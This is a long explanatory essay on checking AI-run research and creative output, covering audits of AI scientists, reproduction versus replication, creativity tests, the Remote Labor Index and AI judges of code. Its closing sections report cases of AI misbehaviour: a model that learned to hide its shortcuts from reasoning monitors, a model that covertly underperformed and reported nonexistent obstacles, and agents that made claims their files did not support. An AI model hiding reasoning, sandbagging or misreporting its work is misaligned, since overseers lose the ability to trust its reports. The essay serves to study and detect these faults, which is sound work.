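For the metrics test, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable scores. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, and the other to rows with many different colours. If a program gets a four-shape row wrong and a one-shape row right, its ordinary accuracy is 50% but its shape-weighted score is 20%. They then mislabelled some of the rows with the most shapes, or the most colours, to make one of the two scores look worse.

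Neither system consistently picked the more flattering score. When the instructions listed the shape-weighted score first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less flattering one. When they listed the colour-weighted score first, it reported both scores in 17 of 20 runs. It left out the less flattering score in the other three, but three runs are too few to show a pattern. The AI Scientist reported neither score in 16 of its 40 runs and used its own measures instead. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but a reader still can't rely on a measure that a system chose because of its position in the instructions.

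The clearest fault was selection after the fact. Both systems try several experiments, then use a language model to score them and pick the best. Luo and colleagues gave this model five experiments ranked from best to worst, then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and vice versa. They repeated this 200 times for each system.

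| Experiment the system picked | Agent Laboratory, before and after the swap | AI Scientist, before and after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5%, then 43.5% | 82%, then 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1%, then 10% | 0%, then 49% |

Only the test scores had changed, so they must have caused the shift. The choice is defensible, because someone who just wants the best program has reason to consider its score on 10,000 test examples. The fault is using those examples to choose the program and then reporting the same score as if it came from an untouched holdout. With five programs of equal quality and 10,000 examples, this would inflate the score by only about half a percentage point. The same scorer would inflate it more with a small test set or hundreds of attempts.

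### What an auditor can find in the logs

Luo and colleagues next tested whether a reviewer could detect these faults. For each of the four, they collected 200 AI-run projects, half with the fault and half without. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, the trace logs and the code. Its accuracy was 51% from the paper alone, about chance, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

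Accuracy improved most for leakage, from 45.5% to 80%. Leakage was rare in the projects, so Luo and colleagues had planted it by changing the code and editing the logs to match. It may have been impossible to detect from the papers alone. For selection after the fact, which occurred without planting, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70%. An auditor with the logs can see the discarded experiments and compare them with the one in the paper.

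This is good evidence for Luo and colleagues' recommendation that journals require the logs and code of AI-run research. It doesn't show how much the logs contribute by themselves, because the auditor received them together with the code. It also doesn't show that human specialists would do as badly with the paper alone.

The auditor's 74% accuracy is also too low for rejecting papers automatically. The auditor caught 78% of the faulty projects but wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones, so if a tenth of submitted papers had a given fault, more than three quarters of the papers it flagged would not have that fault. It would be more useful for deciding which papers to examine last, since only about 3% of the unflagged papers would have the fault.

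### Correct numbers from a different method

Luo and colleagues tested systems from 2025, but a more recent audit found related problems. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 96 of the 188 reports that AutoSOTA, an automated research system, had released with code. They could not check the rest, mostly because the data or trained models were unavailable. Three AI models searched the code for discrepancies with the reports, and three of the researchers verified the models' findings.

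In 28 of the 96 projects, the code did not match the report. The most common problem, found in ten projects, was code that used a substantially different method from the one described. Seven projects had leakage, so the clean result for the two earlier systems doesn't apply to AI-run research in general. Only one project had results written directly into the code, and none had a fabricated dataset.

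According to one report, a new technique reduced a program's error in estimating a treatment's effect from 0.1829 to 0.1539. The technique was supposed to give the program an estimate of how likely each person was to receive the treatment, but the code used a different technique. Even if 0.1539 is correct, somebody who follows the report's description may see no improvement.

The reported numbers were reproduced in 33 of the 96 projects. The code didn't match the report in eight of those 33 (24%), compared with 20 of the other 63 (32%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so reproducing a number gave hardly any information about whether the described method had produced it.

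A failed rerun does not necessarily mean that the reported result is wrong. One project reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but Shen and colleagues' auditing program got 30.66. The file meant to contain the trained model was a web page, so the program could run only the last part of the work. The program rightly recorded the project as blocked rather than contradicted. On another project, OpenAI's Codex took a shortcut to save computing time and wrongly concluded that nobody could verify the reported improvement.

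The auditing program flagged 39 of the 96 projects for mismatched code, and 23 of those flags were right. Shen and colleagues also tried a version of Luo and colleagues' method adapted to this task. It found all 28 faulty projects, but its overall accuracy was only 31%, so it must have flagged 94 of the 96. The comparison is a little unfair because the original method looked for different faults, but it shows that a high detection rate means little unless the rate of false alarms is also known.

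Some developers now build such checks into the research systems themselves. *ARIS* (2026) describes a system whose agents sometimes made claims that their output files didn't support, or treated a model's own answers as the correct ones. The developers added a three-stage audit. The first stage examines how the agents ran the evaluation, and the second links each result to a claim. In the third, a fresh AI reviewer, preferably from a different family of models, compares the draft with the raw results. The audit doesn't stop the work, but a result that fails the first stage can't count as full support for a claim.

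### False voids at the edge of a survey

Cosmologist Paul Sutter had a problem that comparing a paper with its code would not have solved. More than a decade ago he built VIDE, a program that searches maps of galaxies for voids, the vast empty regions between galaxies. He recounts in *AI Made Me Look Foolish. Then I Learned* (Nautilus, 2026) that he presented a major update to his collaborators that February. AI agents had rewritten the core of the program, made the plots and drafted the commentary. The new version was ten times as fast and could handle surveys a hundred times larger.

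Ten minutes into the talk, a collaborator asked how the program treated the edges of a survey. Sutter answered, the collaborator asked again and pointed, and Sutter saw that the method and everything that depended on it were wrong. He had felt no doubt during weeks of work. He thinks "a couple hours" with the new method would have been enough to find the error.

Sutter doesn't say exactly what the error was, but the edges of a survey are difficult for VIDE to handle. VIDE gives each galaxy a cell, made up of all the points closer to that galaxy than to any other. A large cell means the galaxy has few neighbours, so the density there is low. The program treats these densities as a landscape and identifies its basins as voids. A galaxy at the edge of the survey has neighbours the telescope never recorded, so its cell can spread into unobserved space, and a crowded region may look empty.

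*VIDE 2.0* (Sutter and Wandelt, 2026), published in November, appears to be the finished update. The program marks the galaxies nearest to an edge or a hole in the survey and gives their cells a volume of almost zero. These cells then act as walls that no void can spread past. In one survey with a complicated outline, this affected 42,017 of 164,647 galaxies, about a quarter, so a mistake in how the program treats them would matter.

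Even correct code can give wrong results at the edges of a survey. The user supplies a map of the area the survey covered, and the program processes it at some resolution. If the resolution is too coarse, the program fails to mark some edge galaxies and reports false voids. If it is too fine, tiny holes in the map break up real voids, and in the same survey this reduced the number of usable voids by a factor of about 100. The code runs normally in both cases, so Sutter and Wandelt added a rule that sets the resolution from the map and the typical distance between galaxies.

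Comparing the new program with the old one would not have settled whether the February version was right. Sutter had changed the edge method on purpose, so the two versions should have differed there. A *known-answer test* would have been better. The tester creates data for which the right result is known and checks that the program finds it. For VIDE, this could have worked as follows:

1. Take a simulated universe with galaxies throughout, run the program and keep the list of voids.
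2. Delete every galaxy that the real survey could not have seen, and run the program again.
3. Match the two lists. Voids far from an edge should be almost unchanged, and a void that appears only in the second list, next to an edge, is probably false.

Sutter already had the means to do this. Sutter, Lavaux and colleagues (2013), in *Voids in the SDSS DR9*, had compared voids among simulated galaxies with and without the outline of a real survey. The outline reduced the number of voids per unit of volume to a third and made the average void about 30% more elongated, but hardly changed how density varied from the centre outwards. A lower count does not by itself indicate a bug, so the tester has to compare individual voids. Without knowing what the error was, nobody can be sure this test would have exposed it, but the test examines exactly the part that failed.

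AI assistance doesn't always end this way. In *Vibe physics*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) reports guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical physics calculation without touching a file himself. He got a rigorous paper in two weeks instead of the usual year, but it took more than 110 drafts, and he had to catch a good deal of invention and bluffing by the model. Both cases are scientists' accounts of their own work, so they can't show how often such projects succeed. In both, though, noticing what was wrong required a person who knew the subject.

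### Reproduction and replication

*Reproduction* means obtaining the reported result again from the claimant's own code and data, while *replication* means obtaining it with independently made code or data. The two checks expose different errors, though people often use the words interchangeably.

| Error | Reproduction | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| The report gives a number that the code doesn't produce | Exposes it | Shows only that something is wrong |
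| Somebody wrote the result directly into the code | Misses it, because the code prints the same number again | Usually exposes it |
| The code uses a different method from the one described | Misses it | Can expose it, if the new code follows the description |
| The test data leaked into training | Misses it | Exposes it if the new data have no such overlap |
| The best of many results was lucky | Misses it | Usually exposes it with new data |
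| The benchmark was too easy or the metric unsuitable | Misses it | Exposes it only if the replicator chooses a different one |

Given the same input, Sutter and Wandelt's program VIDE now produces bit-for-bit identical files, and an automatic check compares its output with stored results whenever somebody changes the code. Both features are valuable, because the old version placed random points along the edges and gave slightly different voids each time. But neither feature shows that the voids are correct. A program with a wrong edge method could also produce identical files every time, and if the stored results had come from such a program, the check would reject the correction.

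Another team would replicate a list of voids by searching the same survey with a program it wrote itself. Several such programs exist, and studies comparing them generally find that they broadly agree on matters such as where the emptiest points lie. One of them, VAST, treats edge galaxies similarly to VIDE, so both could make the same mistake there. A program that works on a different principle would be a more independent check.

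AI systems may also be better at running a study's original code than at redoing its analysis. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* reports that results on two similar benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard and ReplicationBench, contradict each other, and infers that at least one benchmark fails to measure the intended ability. A simpler explanation may be that CORE-Bench gives an agent the original code to run, while ReplicationBench requires it to redo the analysis in astrophysics papers, which is much harder.

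### The materials of the A-Lab

Repeating an experiment doesn't expose an error in interpretation if everyone makes the same one. In November 2023 a team in Berkeley reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab, a laboratory run by robots and AI, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted over 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified each product from its diffraction pattern, the way its crystals scatter X-rays.

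Chemists including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the patterns and concluded in 2024 that none of the compounds was new. They thought about two thirds were probably known materials in which different elements share the same positions at random. The project's computer predictions had given each element its own positions. The two arrangements can scatter X-rays in almost the same way, except that the ordered one adds some faint peaks. Software that doesn't consider the disordered version can easily misidentify a known material as new.

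If another laboratory had followed the same recipe, it would probably have got the same powder and the same diffraction pattern, and the same software would have classified the material as new again. An independent reading of the existing data exposed the problem. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied that a person could analyse the patterns better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots did make a range of materials with little help, so that narrower claim is much better supported than the claim of discovery. The critics said the field still had to find a reliable way to analyse diffraction patterns automatically.

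### An AI audit of astrophysics

In November 2026, Casey Handmer announced on X that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The announcement mentioned 150,000 indexed papers and 50,000 audited ones. But *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that the check of the 50,000 looked mainly for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and found very little. The 872 errors came from 659 papers: the 200 most cited, and another 459 from a later pass. That is an average of 1.3 major errors per paper, which is high enough to cast doubt on the detector.

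Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the cases. The first concerned a paper on how the chemical makeup of galaxies changes over time. Torrey thought the paper was perhaps generous in claiming that its simulations matched observations, but found that the evidence supported the claim. Claude's correction relied heavily on one calibration method that specialists generally avoid.

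Durrett concludes that many of the supposed errors are Claude's own mistakes. A few examples aren't enough to estimate how many, and Torrey picked papers he knew. A better test would be to give specialists a random sample of the 872. If they rejected 30 out of 50, for instance, the true share of false alarms would probably be between 46% and 72%. To estimate how many real errors Claude misses, someone could test it on papers whose errors are known from published corrections it hasn't seen.

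## Creative work and other output that no test can settle

People who disagree about a poem may have nothing comparable to the data that specialists can usually consult when they disagree about an astrophysics paper. Some claims about creative work can still be checked, provided people consider each claim separately.

Suppose an AI system composes a song for an advertisement. Its maker could claim any of the following:

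- **The song is finished and usable.** Someone can play it to the end and compare it with what the client ordered.
- **People like it.** Listeners can rate it, or choose between it and other songs.
- **Nobody can tell it from human work.** Listeners can guess who made each song in a mixed set.
- **It is original.** Someone who knows the genre can search for earlier songs like it.
- **The system was creative.** This takes evidence about how the song came about, and some agreement on what creativity is.

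Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. A finished song can be dull. Listeners may love a song that is obviously machine-made, or mistake a clumsy one for human work. A note-for-note copy of a forgotten hit could be finished, popular and impossible to tell from human work, but it would not be original.

An original song doesn't require a creative system either. In a musical dice game published in the 1790s and attributed to Mozart, the player throws two dice for each bar of a minuet and copies the bar that a table lists for that throw. There are hundreds of trillions of possible minuets, so almost every game produces one that nobody has heard. It will be pleasant enough because a composer, who may deserve credit for creativity, wrote all the bars to fit together.

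### Novelty, value and known examples

Much of the literature on creative programs starts with the philosopher Margaret Boden, who argued in *Precis of The creative mind* (1994) that ideas from computing can help explain human creativity. Boden holds that a creative system should produce things that are valuable, novel and surprising. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, objects that it isn't clear how to measure any of the three. Surprise, for instance, depends on the judge, since someone who has read only a couple of detective novels is easier to surprise than someone who has read hundreds.

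Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to their maker (*P-creative*) from ideas that are new to everyone (*H-creative*). A schoolchild who works out a known theorem alone has been P-creative. P-creativity is hard to establish for a language model, because its developer would have to show that the idea was missing from the training data. GPT-5's proof of Noga Alon's result was not H-creative, and it may not have been P-creative either, since a fresh copy of GPT-5 Pro could name Alon's paper.

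Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, tried to quantify such judgements. Judges rate each output from 0 to 1 on *typicality*, how far it belongs to the genre (is this a joke?), and on *quality*, how good an example it is (is it funny?). Ritchie then compares the outputs with the *inspiring set*, the known examples that guided the program's design or that it works from. Most of the 18 criteria are simple averages or proportions.

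In an invented case, a program writes 100 jokes and judges rate 50 of them as good. Forty of the 100 are copied from the inspiring set, including 35 of the good ones, so only 15 of the 60 new jokes are good. The program's success rate is 50% if copies count and 25% if they are excluded, and much of the higher figure is due to whoever chose the examples. Another of Ritchie's criteria measures the share of new outputs that are good but untypical, because Boden gives more credit for good work that departs from the norms of its genre.

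Ritchie admits that there is no obvious place to set the threshold for "good" or "typical", and that the inspiring set may be difficult to define. For a model trained on a large part of the public internet, that set may include most of the well-known works in a genre. The formulas also treat only exact matches as copies, so a stolen joke with one name changed would count as new. They assume that the judges see all of the program's output or a fair sample of it, so they are no use if the maker has already thrown away the bad jokes.

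Colton, Pease and Ritchie (2001) added a check for whether someone has tuned a program to produce particular results. The tester removes a piece of the program's input knowledge and runs it again. If the good outputs that disappear are all known examples, that knowledge was only helping the program to reproduce them. This check takes little computation for examples in a prompt but a great deal for training data, because the developers would have to train the model again.

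### Whether the process counts

Ritchie deliberately ignores how a program works. He argues that people usually judge human artists by their work because they can't observe what went on in the artist's mind. He also sees a risk of circularity, because researchers who define creativity as the use of a certain mechanism can no longer investigate which mechanisms lead to it.

Simon Colton, who developed an automated artist called The Painting Fool, came to disagree. Colton (2008), in *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, imagines an art lover looking at two paintings of apparently random dots. The first painter explains that each dot represents a friend, its colour shows the painter's feelings about that friend, and its position shows how close they are. The second painter mixed random colours and dabbed them on. The art lover wants the first painting, but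 a week later can't tell which one it was and is inconsolable. Colton thinks this preference is perfectly reasonable. If so, judges who see only the finished pictures lack information that matters to buyers.

Colton therefore proposes that software should count as creative only if people perceive its behaviour as skilful, appreciative and imaginative. AARON, a painting program that the artist Harold Cohen developed over decades, has skill and arguably imagination. But it can't judge the value of its pictures, and Cohen decided each morning which ones to keep. Colton concludes that AARON is not creative. Cohen didn't consider it creative either, although Colton and colleagues noted that many other people did.

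Perceptions are easy to influence, which is a problem for this proposal. The Painting Fool adds its strokes to the canvas one at a time, and its website is written as if the program were speaking. Colton has anecdotal evidence that people value a picture more when they can watch the strokes appear than when the software produces it quickly, even though the slow animation doesn't change any of the program's decisions.

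A story about how a work was made is a further claim that can be tested. The first painter should be able to name the friend behind each dot, and to give the same answers next month. If a program supposedly paints the mood of a photograph, a tester can give it a cheerful and a gloomy photograph of the same person and see if the style changes. The Painting Fool could change style in a similar way when Colton's team connected it to software that detects emotions in video clips. But the team had tagged about fifty painting styles with emotions, such as vivid colours for "happy", so the team deserves some of the credit for appreciation.

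### The Lovelace Test and its successor

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, had "no pretensions to *originate* anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, made this remark into a test. They wanted an alternative to the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, because they thought it encouraged programmers to build tricks. As Riedl states the conditions, a system passes the Lovelace Test if:

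1. it produces some output
2. it does so through processes it can repeat, so the output is not a hardware fluke
3. its designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

Riedl reports the objection that no system could ever pass, because anyone able to build the system could also explain its output, given enough time. Even if the system learns from data, its builders could work out which data it would have needed to produce that output.

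Whether today's language models pass depends on what counts as an explanation. A developer can say that the model learned patterns from a huge amount of text and picks each word according to its probability. If that is enough, every poem the model writes has an explanation and the model always fails. If the developer must explain why the fourth line mentions a heron, the model will nearly always pass, however bad the poem is, because the conditions don't include quality. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) makes the related point that a surprising result isn't necessarily a creative one.

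The third condition also makes creativity depend on what the makers know. If researchers later learned to trace the heron to its source, the poem would no longer pass the test, though neither the poem nor the model had changed. The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) credits the test with several insights but finds it rather abstract.

Riedl's revision, the Lovelace 2.0 Test, drops the demand for an inexplicable result. A human evaluator chooses a type of work and a set of constraints. For example, Riedl suggests a story in which aliens kidnap a lovestruck boy, and the girl he loves saves the world with a talking cat's help. A referee who knows the type of work can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. The system passes if the evaluator agrees that the result is a story and meets the constraints.

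To compare systems, each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another in every round until the system fails. If three evaluators see their first failure in rounds 4, 6 and 8, the system has passed 3, 5 and 7 rounds, an average of 5. (Riedl's printed formula gives 6, because it counts the failed round as well. This doesn't affect the ranking of systems.)

The scores are comparable only if the constraints are about equally hard, and Riedl concedes that measuring their difficulty needs more work. Ten constraints on the characters' names are easier to meet than one that requires an ending to be both surprising and fair. The *Creativity and Machine Learning* survey objects that the test takes a massive amount of human work. The test also has no score at which a system would count as creative or intelligent.

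According to Riedl, no story generator could pass his test in 2014. A current chatbot can write the story with the talking cat in seconds, which is good evidence that it can follow complicated instructions. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) calls it compelling evidence of intelligence when a system meets such constraints as well as an average person. Meeting them is much weaker evidence that the story is good. Riedl's evaluators ignore aesthetic merit and expect no more than an unskilled amateur could produce, so a story can meet every constraint and still be stale.

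### What blinded judges can establish

Checking a claim about merit requires asking people, and their answers depend heavily on how they are asked. In a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had 1,634 people read ten poems each. Five were by a well-known poet, such as Emily Dickinson or T. S. Eliot, and five were ChatGPT 3.5's imitations of that poet. The researchers used the first poems the model produced instead of picking the best. Readers were right 46.6% of the time when guessing whether a person or an AI had written a poem.

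People who can see no difference should be right about half the time. Over more than 16,000 guesses, the readers' accuracy of 46.6% is too far below 50% to be explained by chance. They seem to have noticed a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI's poems were easier to understand, and that non-expert readers mistook the difficulty of the real ones for a machine's incoherence. The result supports the claim that ordinary readers could not identify the AI's poems, but it doesn't show that the poems were the same in kind as the real ones, or that a scholar of Dickinson would have been fooled.

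In a second experiment, 696 other people rated poems for qualities such as beauty and rhythm. The AI's poems generally got better ratings, but the ratings also depended on what people were told about a poem's origin. People who were told that an AI had written a poem rated it lower than people who were told that a human had, whoever had really written it.

This is good evidence that non-expert readers liked the imitations, but it isn't evidence of originality, because the model's task was to write like somebody else. The model is also several generations old, so the study can't show how a current one would do.

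A sound comparison doesn't have to be this large, but the organiser should settle how it will run before anyone sees the results. The organiser should write the brief first, because a judge who decides what a striking picture was supposed to be only after seeing it will rarely find that it failed. The organiser should also remove file names and other clues to a work's origin and show the works in random order. Neither the company that made the AI nor the company's critics should choose which of the AI's works the judges see.

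The number of works matters as much as the number of judges. Ratings from a thousand readers of one AI poem can show quite precisely how much people like that poem, but they show little about the next one the system will write. The organiser should also report how often the judges agreed. If they split evenly over every poem, an average rating hides that half of them disliked each one.

### The Remote Labor Index

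Judges of commissioned work can ask whether the client would accept it, which is a narrower question than whether it is good. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked human judges this question for 240 freelance projects, including animations, floor plans, games and sound effects. Professionals had already completed every project, most of them for paying clients. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

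For each project, an AI agent received the same brief and input files as the professional. Three judges then compared the two results and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. They were not supposed to penalise the AI for a minor omission if the professional had made a similar one. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

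At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. They were mostly cheap ones, worth $1,720 out of a total of nearly $144,000. The judges' written reasons show how the agents failed:

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

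Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, and in one set of pictures a house changed appearance from view to view. Noticing faults like these doesn't require taste, so many of the early verdicts were easy. The successes included logos, advertisements and sound effects for a retro video game.

The judges knew which version was the AI's because the professional's work served as the reference, and the poetry study suggests that this could have biased them against the AI's version. Two of the researchers repeated the comparison for 50 random projects and found no wrong rejections of the AI's work. By the rule of three, this puts the rate of wrong rejections below about 6%, but the check would not have revealed a bias that the researchers shared with the judges.

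Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work failed, so they would have agreed about that often by chance. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree on 0.97² + 0.03² of the projects, or about 94%. The figure therefore can't show that the judges agreed on which few deliverables deserved to pass. Better evidence comes from a second exercise, in which judges compared two AI deliverables and could prefer either or neither. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random answers.

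A blinded version could hide which deliverable came from the AI and which from the professional, and ask about each one separately. Some of the professionals' work would probably fail too, as 32% of the human-written patches did when METR showed them to maintainers. The index counts the professional's version as a success by definition, so it has no baseline for how often human work fails.

Scores have risen quickly since the launch. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 of the 240 projects. Allowing for chance in which projects were included, the rate for similar work is probably between 35% and 48%, so chance can't explain the rise from 2.5%.

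The increase may have causes other than better models. In the 2025 tests, agents using the researchers' own computer setup normally had an hour per project, and the average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate. By the time of Fable 5, agents had up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 to $150 and a second agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would. Someone deciding whether to hire an AI will want it tested with all this help, but the increase then measures the whole system, not just the model.

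Anyone comparing scores also has to check that people did the judging. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it gave earlier models about the same pass rate as human judges. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people passed 6.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help tell which of two models is better, but not how many projects a client would accept.

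Even the 41.3% figure applies only to the kinds of work in the index. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to the client, which are probably harder for an AI, and most writing, which AI systems could often do already. Employers may also have different standards from clients. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks and that none, including Fable 5.2, met its standard for employees.

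One of the projects shows how a good-looking result can mislead a judge. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model delivered with it was malformed and had no surface textures. A judge had to open the 3D model to find this out.

### A game in which the player's choices do nothing

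A game can also have this kind of hidden fault. One brief in the Remote Labor Index is for a browser game called Mega Merge. Objects fall into a box, two identical objects merge into a higher-level one, and the player tries to score as many points as possible before the box fills.

An AI system might deliver a polished fruit-merging game in which fruit bounces, merges with a satisfying sound and disappears while the score climbs. But merging triggers only an animation and a sound. The score goes up by a random amount every second, and the game stops after two minutes however full the box is.

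A screenshot, a video or an automated test that checks whether the page loads and the score changes would not reveal this fault. Even playing the game may not reveal it, because a sensible player merges fruit all the time and sees the score rise, so the two seem connected. The index's judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison, and someone who played normally for that long could easily miss the fault.

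A tester can detect the fake game by playing badly on purpose, either by dropping every piece in the same corner or by not touching the controls. In the game the client ordered, a careless player's box would fill early and the score would stay low, but in the fake one, careless and careful players both last two minutes and do equally well.

Because the scores are partly random, a few games may not be enough. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, and the tester has a script play 50 games carefully and another 50 carelessly. If the player's choices make no difference, the two averages should usually be within about 40 points of each other. A much larger gap would show that the choices matter.

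The tester can then try the rules one at a time. The tester runs the game twice from the same position with the same random numbers, dropping a cherry onto another cherry in one run and beside it in the other. Only the first run should add points for a merge, and it should leave a new piece that can itself merge. The tester then fills the box to test how the game ends. Finding the lines of code that change the score would confirm the diagnosis.

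A game can be good even if the player's choices do nothing. Children enjoy snakes and ladders, though the dice decide everything. The fake Mega Merge could get excellent ratings from players who never notice that their choices have no effect. The test shows only that the fake isn't the game in the brief, in which players raise their score by managing the space in the box.

A tester can use much the same method on an interactive story that supposedly depends on the reader's decisions, by reading it twice with opposite choices and comparing the endings.

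## Who should check, and what the claimant owes

The maker of the fake Mega Merge could have found its fault by comparing careful play with careless play. But if the AI system that wrote the game also wrote its tests, it might have checked only that the score rises, because a rising score was all it had built.

A check is *independent* to the extent that the checker can be right when the maker is wrong. What the checker shares with the maker reduces this independence, and four things matter most:

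- the same model, since a second copy may misread a requirement just as the first did
- the same tests, which will miss the same errors again
- the same data, which may be out of date or wrongly labelled for both
- the same interests, because a checker who gains from a good result has less reason to look for a bad one.

Suppose an AI system writes 100 wrong programs, and its tests and a second reviewer would each accept 20 of them. If their errors are unrelated, the reviewer accepts about a fifth of the 20 that passed the tests, so about four wrong programs pass both checks. If the tests and the review are based on the same misreading of the task, all 20 may pass both. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an AI worker and an AI judge that agree because both rely on one outdated source. The paper argues that a judge adds most when it reads evidence the worker did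 not use.

*VerifierBench* (2026) gives an example of a shared assumption escaping notice. An AI agent wrote a program to check repairs to Django. The program passed the agent's own tests but rejected all four correct repairs because they changed a file it had needlessly ruled out. A second agent running on the same model wrote a program that accepted all four. Both programs rejected all ten faulty repairs. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

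| Checker | What it usually shares with the maker | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that did the work | Everything | It can mention steps nobody else noticed |
| A second AI as judge | Similar training, and often the same files | It is cheap enough to read every change |
| The claimant's staff | Tests, data and interests | They can see failed runs and unreleased code |
| An outside expert | Sometimes data or funding | They know what a good result should look like |
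| A hostile stranger | Only what is public | They badly want to find a fault |

### The agent's own report

If an agent admits to taking a shortcut, the checker knows where to look. A report that mentions no shortcuts is much weaker evidence that the agent took none, and training can weaken that evidence further.

Google described an accident of this kind in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of cheating. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts. It failed to mention 11.2% of them at the start of the run and 36.4% at the end.

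*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further figures from Google's safety report: during the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while solution features that usually accompany cheating became 26% more common. Anyone who counted only the words would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. But this was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model, so the percentages don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

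Such a change affects how often a clean report, meaning one that mentions no shortcut, is wrong. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 20% of its tasks and never reports one it didn't take. If it fails to report 11.2% of its shortcuts, about 2.7% of its clean reports are wrong. If it fails to report 36.4%, about 8.3% are wrong.

According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic mistakenly exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward. The same error affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. An outsider can't tell from a model's reasoning whether an accident like this has happened, and even the developer may not notice.

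Agents can also be wrong when they report failure. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI researchers who saw the model report obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. So a checker should compare any report with the files and with a log recorded by separate software.

### How often AI judges of code are wrong

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested AI judges on patches from 35 versions of a coding agent, covering 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The judges were GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. An outage removed a fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, from the main analysis. Each judge read the issue and the patch and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. Li then compared the verdicts with the test results.

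The judges accepted more of the failed patches when these came from more capable agents. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of a different agent. The reason may be that stronger agents make subtler mistakes, but the study can't establish this. The tests are also an imperfect standard, as METR's maintainers showed, and nobody has yet reviewed Li's patches by hand.

This pattern can make a new agent look better than an old one when it isn't. Suppose both agents get 60% of their patches right, and a judge accepts 95% of the right ones. It also accepts 20% of the old agent's wrong patches and 35% of the new agent's. The old agent then scores 65% and the new one 71%.

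Measuring the judge's errors on the old agent and correcting for them doesn't help. The usual correction takes the judge's overall acceptance rate, subtracts the 20% rate at which it accepts wrong patches, and divides by the difference between 95% and 20%. This gives the old agent its true 60%, but it gives the new one (0.71 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 68%, so the false improvement grows from six points to eight. In Li's data, the same kind of correction raised the average error in comparisons from 3.8 percentage points to 19.5. Li recommends checking a sample of both agents' current work instead.

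Li made 60 comparisons between an agent and its successor, using three judges on each of 20 pairs. In eight comparisons, the judge's verdicts alone indicated an upgrade that the test results could not establish. Li had also expected judges to accept more failed patches after reading the agent's own closing message, but found no such effect.

AI judges also reject correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a correct and a faulty solution to each of more than 700 small programming tasks. The models often rejected the correct solution, and did so more often when the researchers also asked for an explanation and a corrected version. Jin and Chen think such requests may encourage a model to look for faults that aren't there. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the rates probably differ for current models.

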